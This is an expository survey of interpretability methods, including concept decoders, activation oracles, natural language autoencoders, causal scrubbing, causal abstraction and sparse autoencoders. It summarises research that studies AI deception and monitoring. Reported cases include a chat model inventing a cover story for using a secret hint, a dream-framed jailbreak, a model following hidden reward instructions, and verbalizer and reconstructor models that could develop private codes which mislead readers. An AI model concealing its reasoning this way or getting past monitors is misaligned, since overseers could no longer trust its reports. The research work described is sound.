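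### Predictive Concept Decoders

Several groups now train one model to describe another. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post about one of these methods, places the method between Gao's ambitious program and the pragmatic program. The idea is to train an AI assistant on a task it can do well only by learning a great deal about another model's internal structure, and then make what the assistant has learned readable.

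Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small chat model. Their assistant has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the chat model's activations at one layer, 4,096 numbers per token, and scores them against a dictionary of 32,768 patterns, each a candidate concept. It keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. For example, if there were four patterns with scores of 4.1, 0.3, 2.7 and 0.9, and the encoder kept two, the result would be 4.1, 0, 2.7 and 0.

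The decoder is a copy of the chat model with additional trainable weights. It receives the 16 concepts for each token and a question in ordinary English, but not the original activations, and writes an answer. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many possible questions.

Training has two stages. In the first, Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. The chat model processes the first 32 tokens, the encoder summarizes its activations on tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder predicts the last 16. Because this requires no labels, training data is almost unlimited. Nearly a third of the concepts fell out of use in one long run, until the team added a loss term that revived them. In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to answer questions about what the chat model assumes about its user, such as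 whether the user is married. A separate automatic procedure writes a short description of each concept from the texts in which the concept is most active.

The decoder sometimes revealed things that the chat model didn't report. In one test, the team gave the chat model the answer to questions such as "What is the 9,950th prime?" and called it a top-secret shortcut. When the team later asked whether it had used a shortcut, the chat model tended to make up a clever calculation, while the decoder often mentioned the secret hint. In another test, the team tricked the chat model into giving dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The decoder recognized the dangerous request 50% of the time using only the chat model's activations on the prompt, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time.

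However, the decoder revealed the secret hint most often when the team removed the 16-concept limit and gave it all the activations. Removing the limit also more than tripled its success on another trick prompt. In these cases, the short, readable list had left out information needed for the answer.

The list gives people a way to check the decoder's answers. When the chat model refuses a harmful request, it usually says it is concerned about the user's safety. When asked whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. Huang and colleagues count it as supporting evidence that a concept related to the law was among the most active in 48 of 50 refusals. But the full description of that concept also covers full stops and references to future events, so its presence is weak support for the decoder's answer.

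The evidence about an arithmetic mistake was better. The chat model often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers about such comparisons. Concepts related to dates were among the most active over 90% of the time. The concept list shows only that the date concept is present, but earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error, which shows that the concept affects the answer.

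More training data made the concepts easier to interpret, but the gains began to level off after about 100 million tokens. Sparse autoencoders that kept 50 features active then did better.

### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called activation oracles, to answer any question about another model's activations without using a list of concepts. The method adds those activations to the oracle's own at placeholder tokens in the prompt. The roughly one million training examples included questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

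In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word that other researchers had trained models to hint at but never say. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On three of four such tasks, oracles did at least as well as the best method of any kind, including methods that only question the model.

An oracle might reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says makes oracles hard to evaluate. To guard against this, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people and showed each model only a name. The oracles had to supply details such as the person's favorite food. They were right about 14% of the time for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, so they can recover some information that is not in the text. But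 they often guess wrong and don't indicate how sure they are.

A natural language autoencoder needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the English and tries to rebuild the activation. The measure of success is

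1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations),

which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this score requires the English to be true or even readable, so the team first trained both copies on summaries of the text, written by Claude.

The method helped Anthropic investigate an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began to answer, as though the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

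Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. For example, the description of a text about a Korean dynasty might name a historical source the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighboring tokens. They could check claims about the text this way, but not claims about the model's reasoning.

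### A test on ordinary behavior

Most of the evidence for these tools comes from models with a secret or a hidden goal that researchers put there. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the tools on behavior that had arisen without any such intervention. Their procedure, called CHIVE, has four steps:

1. A model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
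2. A second model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behavior.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs.
4. A judge decides how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code in which randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers contained the error, so the original names had apparently misled Gemma.

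The experiments supplied questions with known answers about whether a particular edit would change the frequency of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. The team kept only clear cases, in which the real change was at least 50 points or at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each edit would have that effect. In one condition it saw only the conversation transcript. In the others it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

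None of the tools helped Opus tell true claims about Gemma from false ones. The team measured this by the chance that Opus gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. On 1,294 claims, the tools changed this figure by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same for a second target model, for predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another AI model spent a night trying to improve the instructions for using the tools.

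Opus did use the tools, but the gains and losses canceled out. In the randomNum case, the natural language autoencoder's description referred to a random integer "between min and max", which pointed to the right cause. Other outputs missed the cause or misled Opus. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, which Opus could already see in the transcript, but they hardly ever connected the two. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behavior.

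This may also explain why the tools do better on models with implanted secrets. A secret word stands out because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually something in the prompt, and readers cannot tell from a list of the concepts present which one mattered.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also questioned how much the tools add when researchers use them to come up with explanations. They took four cases from the paper on natural language autoencoders, including the unexpected Russian, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behavior. In every case, the models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

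The negative result applies only to tools that read activations. The study excluded tools that change the prompt or the activations, because an agent using them could have run the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. The result therefore doesn't count against steering vectors, or against circuits, which describe connections as well as what is active. Most of the behaviors were also simple, and a model may represent something like an attempt to fool a grader more distinctly than a confusion about variable names. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues still consider the tools valuable for detecting what a model represents, but advise treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

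### Fluent descriptions that are wrong

Testing a faulty circuit diagram may expose its errors, but a false paragraph can read as smoothly as a true one. In a natural language autoencoder, the two copies of the model, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, could also develop a private code. The verbalizer might learn to write "the text mentions a king" for some unrelated property, and the reconstructor could learn to recover that property from the phrase. The explanation would then score highly even though it was false.

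*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that pairs trained together consistently developed such codes in an artificial setting where the truth was known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own models, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. But a false statement stays false when paraphrased, so this test might miss a code made of false statements.

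Accurate reconstruction also shows only that a description distinguishes one activation from others, which it can do without describing the activation well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but he took this mostly as a sign that the training had worked, not that the descriptions were good.

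Defenders of these methods reply that people can test a description by what it predicts, even if they can't check every sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to give an odd number, while its hidden instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even one. They edited the description of one activation to say that even numbers earned a penalty, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. Opus gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making those words more likely.

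Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested another kind of prediction by adding and subtracting activations, as in "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy". The descriptions of the resulting activations mostly named the expected answer, which would be "Rome" in this example, and rarely mentioned the subtracted word.

Testing predictions can also expose descriptions that merely sound good. In the CHIVE study, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to write explanations of their own behavior and checked whether another model could use them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, and so misled strong ones.

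However, good predictions don't show that a description matches what happens inside a model. The same team trained models to answer only yes or no about how edits affected their own behavior, and the models became about as accurate as Opus 4.8. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted the original model's behavior equally well without access to that model's activations.

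## Whether a stated concept can be shown to be the one the network uses

To label a neuron "days of the week" is to claim at least two things. One is that the neuron is active when the text names a day and inactive otherwise. The other is that the network uses the neuron as information about the day, for example when it completes "The day after Monday is". Supporters of exact explanations need tests that can refute either claim and rule out all explanations but one. Existing tests have refuted many explanations, but several incompatible ones often pass.

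### Predicting when a feature is active

The simplest test uses a description of a neuron to predict when the neuron will be active. Suppose the description says that the neuron responds to days. A researcher tries 20 sentences that name a day, and the neuron is active on the day in 15 of them, so the description's precision is 15/20, or 75%. She then searches a large collection of text for words that activate the neuron and finds 30, of which 15 are days, so its recall is 15/30, or 50%. Low precision means that the description is too broad, and low recall means that it leaves out other things the neuron responds to.

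In 2023 OpenAI published descriptions, written by GPT-4, of about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these descriptions, all in the top 0.6% by OpenAI's own score. They averaged 64% precision and 50% recall. A neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

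OpenAI's score missed such errors because it relied on ten passages per neuron: the five that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. Suppose GPT-4 labels a neuron "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron is active only on "2000". Half of the label is wrong, but the score can detect this only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If 1% of all passages contain it, the chance is about 5%, so the label will probably get a perfect score.

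Huang, Geiger and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL used the neurons as described. They explain the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model should complete with "2024". A researcher replaces the activations of a set of neurons with their activations from a run on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer "2001". The team made swaps like this in tasks such as naming a country's capital and choosing a verb's tense. Swapping the neurons that GPT-4 had labeled with the relevant concept mostly had no more effect than swapping neurons picked at random. Swapping all the neurons in a layer, or in several consecutive layers, did change the answers, so those layers carried the information. But the team found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough.

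Features from sparse autoencoders should be easier to describe than single neurons, which often have several meanings. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had a language model describe the features in dictionaries of about 32,000. They scored each description on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62. These scores measure something slightly different from precision and recall, but they too are well short of what an exact label would need.

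### Causal scrubbing

Predicting when one feature is active doesn't show how features work together. To test an explanation of a whole mechanism, researchers can use causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, introduced in *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022. A hypothesis about a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. Causal scrubbing swaps all of them at random and measures how much worse the network performs.

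Suppose a network reads three numbers and outputs "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher thinks that part A of the network checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results, while part C and the third number don't matter. If she is right, A's activation on the input 5, 6, 7 should encode only that the first number is greater than 3. It should encode the same thing on the input 8, 0, 4, so she can replace A's activation on the first input with its activation on the second. She can replace C's activation with its activation on any input. If the network still performs as well after many such swaps, her hypothesis passes the test. If A instead encodes the exact size of the number, and D uses it, the swap from 5 to 8 will cause mistakes.

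Gao's team froze unused parts of the network at their average activation. Redwood Research prefers to use activations from other real inputs, because the network may never produce the average value. Activations from other inputs are normal values that carry no information about the current input.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". The hypothesis was that two attention heads check whether the text begins with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. The score is 100% if scrubbing does no harm, and 0% if the network ends up performing as badly as it would with randomly shuffled labels. The hypothesis scored 88% with a detailed account of how the first two heads work, 84% with a detailed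 account of the third head instead, and 72% with both. More detail allows more swaps, which give errors in the hypothesis more chances to lower the score.

The team also tested a popular account of how language models continue a repeated phrase, for example by predicting "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" occurred earlier. The simple version recovered 35% of the performance. Letting information flow along several more paths raised this to 86%.

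A hypothesis can pass the test and still be wrong. If cats and sofas always appear together in the data, the hypotheses "it detects cats" and "it detects sofas" allow the same swaps and get the same score. Sparse autoencoders have a similar limitation. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if two features always occur together, no method that learns only by rebuilding the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

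A hypothesis can also score too well by leaving something out. Some heads in the 2022 circuit for finding the indirect object made the right answer less likely. If a hypothesis leaves out such heads, scrubbing scrambles them, which can improve the network's answers. Suppose errors elsewhere in the hypothesis lower the score by 10 points and scrambling these heads raises it by 10. The score is then 100%, although the explanation is wrong and incomplete. Redwood Research proposed letting an opponent add detail to a hypothesis wherever it would change the score most.

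Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later wrote that it mainly contributed negative results, which persuaded the team to stop working on interpretability a few months afterwards. He thinks one reason few researchers adopted it is that it makes explanations look bad, which he says is "because they actually are unimpressive". Another researcher replied that an explanation of a small network that does modular arithmetic (like adding hours on a clock) had held up quite well. Shlegeris's doubts are about larger models, for which he thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation.

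### Causal abstraction

The swaps a researcher makes in causal scrubbing should change nothing, whereas in causal abstraction she uses a simple program to predict how her swaps should change the answer.

Suppose the program reads four words, works out whether the first pair matches (*L*) and whether the second pair matches (*R*), and then answers "yes" if *L* and *R* are equal. For "cat cat dog fish", *L* is true and *R* is false, so the answer is "no". For "cat cow dog dog", *L* is false. If someone copies this value of *L* into the run on "cat cat dog fish", both *L* and *R* are false and the program answers "yes".

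The researcher then does the same to the network. She copies the activations she thinks stand for *L* from one run to the other and sees whether the network's answer also changes from "no" to "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps on which the network and the program agree. If it is 100%, researchers say the network implements the program. The year test on GPT-2 XL works on the same principle.

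A network may spread *L* over many neurons that also store other things. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the result back into ordinary activations. In the simplest case the map is a rotation, which turns the axes without stretching or bending anything. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to adjust the map so that the network's output after a swap matches the program's as often as possible.

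Someone still has to think of the program to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, since researchers who test the wrong programs may miss structure that is there. The opposite risk is that a wrong program passes the test.

### Counting the explanations that pass

Identifiability, a term from statistics, means that only one explanation fits the evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests interpretability methods for this property on networks small enough for researchers to list the possible explanations.

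One network that Méloux and colleagues study has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways. A program could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It could also check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues count 56 such formulas with at most three levels of steps.

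In one study, researchers first followed the method used in most circuit research, finding a circuit and then interpreting it. They tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons with logical steps that fit the activations. They found an average of 536 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

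They also worked in the other direction, as in causal abstraction, by starting from a program and looking for it in the network. They tested only two programs and found 159 places where one or the other matched the network under interventions with 100% accuracy. Both programs had perfect matches, so neither the program nor its location was unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related general point that agreement under interventions does not determine which part of a network represents which variable in the program.

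XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from random noise that the team sometimes added, so it provides little evidence to tell explanations apart. Larger networks with more to do might be less ambiguous, but the results are mixed. When the team trained one network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations per function fell, with little further drop beyond four functions. But when they kept to one function and increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches in the other direction rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

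Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that gave the right outputs on their own. This evidence is weaker, because testing only a circuit's outputs can easily accept one the network doesn't use, as the search in Gao's sparse models had already shown. The perfect matches under interventions are stronger evidence, but the team could only look for them in very small networks.

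### A map that can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about causal abstraction. If the alignment map may be any reversible function, then almost any program that solves a task matches almost any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all texts can.
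- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign one to each step of the program and still have one to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The proof works because the activations identify the input. Suppose "cat cat dog fish" is input number 17. Its activations differ from those of every other input, so a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table. For these activations, it can output "*L* is true" in one coordinate, because the first pair matches, and "number 17" in the remaining coordinates, even if the network never compared the words.

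A researcher now changes the first coordinate to "*L* is false". No real input produces the resulting combination, "*L* is false, number 17", so the map can convert it back into any activations not already in use. For input 17 with *L* set to false, the program outputs "yes". By the third assumption, some activations make the network output "yes", and the map converts the combination into those. It can do this for every input and every swap, so the network's output always matches the program's. The map does the program's computation, and the network supplies only a label for each input and a way to produce each answer.

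The proof fails if the map has to be linear, as a rotation is. A rotation of a two-dimensional space has only one adjustable number, the angle, which is the same for every input, so it cannot move each input independently. Researchers usually justify this restriction with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts along fixed directions in the space of activations. If the hypothesis is false for some concept, a linear map may miss it. There is evidence of such cases, including a language model that arranges the days of the week in a circle. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this a dilemma, because linear maps may be too weak, while unrestricted maps make the test meaningless.

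The problem can appear even when the maps are limited. The team tested several Pythia language models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, on identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The program for this task finds which of two names is repeated and answers with the other. With a flexible nonlinear map, randomly initialized Pythia models matched the program on 100% of swaps. The program could also be matched to the two smallest trained models in the test, which never learned the task.

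Linear maps gave more plausible results. In the model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose roughly as the model itself learned the task, and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say this result inclines them toward the linear hypothesis, but that they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

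Testing the map on new data provides some protection, but only if the new data differ from the training data in what the map could have memorized. The map generalized well to new sentences with familiar names. But when the team trained it on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, as one would expect if it had memorized the names.

### False matches with linear maps

Some of the same researchers have since found that linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with an imaginary language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The researchers then add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect what the model writes.

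One can plot each sentence as a point, with the gender neuron on the horizontal axis and the direction that controls the verb on the vertical axis. In a made-up example, "the man" is at (−3, −1) and "the woman" is at (3, −1). The model writes "is" for both because the vertical coordinate is negative. Suppose the alignment map treats the diagonal halfway between the two axes as a single feature, and a researcher copies this feature from "the woman" into the run on "the man". The points are 6 apart horizontally, so giving "the man" the same position along the diagonal as "the woman" adds 3 to each of its coordinates. The new point is (0, 2). Its vertical coordinate is positive, so the model writes "the man are".

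The swap has connected two unrelated directions, one that contains information about gender and one that changes the verb, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination of directions a parasite feature. An ordinary run would expose the mistake here, since the model still writes "is" after "the woman". A false hypothesis that agrees with the model's ordinary answers would be harder to catch.

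The team also found parasite features in real language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The linear maps in these experiments were only slightly more flexible than rotations. So the restriction that blocks the 2025 proof removes the worst cases, but high accuracy under swaps still doesn't establish that the network uses the concept.

Published work rarely deals with this problem. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers that make causal claims. None had a section on the assumptions under which its evidence would single out one explanation, and a second audit with a sample of 30 found no such sections either. Many papers instead treated a good score on some test as conclusive. Lin and Liu object that "validation is not identification". They want researchers to state their assumptions, stress-test at least one, and say how the conclusions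 would change if that assumption failed.

### Feature dictionaries that depend on chance and size

Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way to find a network's concepts without first guessing at a program. If a network has a definite set of features, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to be as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the angle between the features' directions, and counted a feature as shared if the angle was less than about 45 degrees for both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that rebuild the activations from it.

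In Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the two dictionaries had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them. In a much smaller Pythia model, dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42%. Among nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the features without a partner were hard to describe, so some may be accidents of training. Others had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, but the other dictionary had no similar feature.

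The overlap also depends on the design of the sparse autoencoder. An older type, which penalizes total activity instead of fixing the number of active features, produced more overlap. Earlier studies of small dictionaries of this type found that over 90% of features were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, so enlarging dictionaries does not seem to bring them closer to a single true list of features.

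Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied the effect of size by comparing a dictionary of 768 features for GPT-2 small with one of 1,536. In the larger dictionary, 657 features (43%) had no close match in the smaller one. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary one at a time usually made its reconstruction of the activations more accurate, so the smaller dictionary had missed real information.

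Some features in the larger dictionaries were combinations of simpler ones, so these dictionaries were not simply more complete. Suppose a network recognizes three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary with one feature for each color and each shape has six features, and represents a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary with one feature for each combination has nine, and represents a blue square with one. Training rewards having fewer active features, so it favors the nine combinations even though they add no information.

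To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the features of a dictionary with about 49,000 entries. This second autoencoder broke an "Albert Einstein" feature down into parts such as "scientists", "famous people", "German" and "words starting with a capital E". To test the breakdowns, they gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the right feature out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the features, so the breakdown is approximate.

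### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that many of these explanations are the same explanation in different notation. Physicists can describe a pendulum by its position and velocity, using Lagrange's equations, or by its position and momentum, using Hamilton's. Méloux and colleagues themselves note that the two theories start from different quantities but always make the same predictions. The dictionaries with six and nine features are similar, since anyone who knows that "blue square" is active also knows that "blue" and "square" are.

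This reply does not cover explanations that differ in more than notation. The 657 unmatched features in GPT-2 small mostly contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and a change of notation cannot add information. The rival programs for XOR always give the same final answer but go through different intermediate steps, so they imply different results when someone alters a step.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can check every network, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by making variants of two networks, altering only parts that play no role in the behavior, and comparing the activations. If a variant of one network is about as similar to the other network as it is to its own original, the two networks probably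 work the same way.

They tried this on the task of deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and built 100 networks for each. Networks that used the same procedure got high scores for equivalence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect-object task, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier researchers who traced the circuits by hand also found that the families differ.

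These results suggest that there are facts about which networks work alike, and that researchers can detect them without naming any concepts. That supports the belief that there is something definite to find, but the method doesn't show which description of a network is right. Two programs that both match one XOR network may not be equivalent, because Sun and Toneva's definition also requires them to match all the same other networks.

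Another reply is that researchers should prefer the simplest explanation. This preference works well against the unrestricted maps in the 2025 proof. A map that stores a separate entry for each input needs an enormous description, so ARC's surprise accounting, or Ayonrinde and Jaburi's penalty for complexity, would rank it below a short rule that works on new names. Simplicity helps less when rival explanations are almost equally simple. Méloux and colleagues found that it could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they ask why anyone should reject an entirely different account because it uses one more neuron.

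Sparse autoencoders have the same difficulty. Their training already rewards one kind of simplicity, having few active features, but the resulting dictionaries still disagree. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the many different solutions that training can converge to. A better measure of simplicity might narrow the choice, but researchers who used probes argued for years about how to weigh a probe's complexity against its accuracy and, according to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, never settled the question.

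Many pragmatic researchers would answer that an explanation does not have to be unique, as long as it predicts what a network will do and lets people change that behavior. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search in roughly this way when critics showed that it could exploit pathways that are normally inactive. Leask and colleagues likewise advise researchers to try dictionaries of several sizes and use the one that works best for their task. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

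On this view, explanations cannot provide everything that exact ones were supposed to. A researcher who finds a feature for deception and can use it to change the model's behavior has learned something, even if another dictionary would divide the activations differently. But some researchers hoped to use a list of a model's features to confirm, for example, that it will never lie, and such a list has to be complete. When a third of the features in one dictionary appear in none of eight others, a feature's absence from any one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

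## Whether a network's concepts can be put into words or formulas

Even if researchers agreed on which concept a network uses, they would still have to state it. Some concepts are easy to state exactly, such as the largest number so far in a list, *m*ₜ = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ). But a network may only approximate such a concept. The small transformers that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest number occasionally got it wrong, so an exact statement of what one of them computes would also have to cover its mistakes.

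Other concepts, such as "cat" and "polite", have no agreed definition to start from.

### Concepts without definitions

The classical theory of concepts holds that a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that all its instances meet and nothing else does. The usual example is "bachelor", meaning an unmarried man. But people cannot supply such conditions for most words. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Many games have winners, but a child throwing a ball against a wall doesn't win anything. Chess takes skill, which doesn't help in roulette because the outcome depends on luck. He concluded that games share no single feature and are connected by overlapping similarities, like the members of a family.

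In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat membership of a category as a matter of degree. For example, they consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Prototype theory, which grew out of this work, holds that a concept is a list of typical features with weights, and that a thing falls under the concept if the weights of the features it has add up to enough. Suppose fur counts for 2 points, whiskers for 3 and pointed ears for 3, and a cat needs at least 6. A hairless cat passes with 6 points, and a rabbit with fur and whiskers fails with 5. But a fox also passes, with 8, so the list needs more features.

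A neuron adds up weighted inputs and applies a cutoff, so a short formula might describe a network's "cat" concept, but each term would need a formula of its own. The network's "whiskers" feature, for example, is a weighted total of simpler features, such as thin lines at various angles, which are weighted totals of pixels. If we replace every term with its formula until only pixels remain, we have copied out the part of the network that computes "cat". A shorter formula has to rely on words like "whiskers", which may not match what the network detects.

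An exact statement of the concept might therefore be as long as that part of the network. A counting argument makes this more plausible. If a network design can produce 2ᵇ different rules for sorting photographs, a complete list of them needs about *b* bits per rule. Fewer than one rule in a thousand can have a description more than 10 bits shorter than that, because there are too few short descriptions. But training does not pick rules at random. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, a network that generalizes has found regularities, so its rule can probably be compressed. The compressed description may still be too long to read.

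### A vague word and an exact rule

Vagueness also seems to be an obstacle. People disagree about whether "Send me the file when you get a chance" is polite, and one person may have no settled opinion. Schut (2025) points out in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* that two people can have different internal definitions even of "cat", and that these definitions change with experience and culture.

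A network's rule can be exact even when the human word for it is vague. Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, treats a property as the set of all possible inputs that have it. Suppose a network scores requests for politeness and labels everything above 0.5 "polite". A request that scores 0.52 is then polite by the network's rule, even if people might disagree about it. The network's weights and the cutoff determine exactly which inputs belong to the set. If the network has no cutoff and passes the score to later layers, a complete description has to give the score for every input, but it is equally exact. The English word "polite" can match either rule only roughly, because it doesn't pick out a definite set.

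Conversely, people may have an exact definition of a concept when the network has only a rough version. Allen trained a small network to choose which chess piece to move, then trained other models to read properties of the board from its activations. One property was whether White was ahead in material, which people can work out by adding up the standard values of the pieces. A linear model got this right for 77% of boards, only slightly better than answering "yes" every time, because White was ahead on 76% of them. Allen describes the linear model's accuracy as high. More complex models reached 81%.

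Vagueness therefore rules out an exact one-word translation, but not an exact description. The obstacle to the description is its length.

### Points, lines and circles

A formula for a concept can be short if the concept has a simple shape in the space of activations. The simplest shape is a single direction, which suits a quantity that can only go up or down. It doesn't suit the days of the week, because they form a cycle, and no order along a line can put every day next to both the day before it and the day after it.

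In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that do not reduce to single directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in one circle and the months in another. If day number *k* is at the point (cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7)), adding three days means turning by 3/7 of a full circle, which takes Monday to Thursday and Saturday to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for sums like these. Other researchers have found numbers arranged in a helix and colors arranged much as people perceive them.

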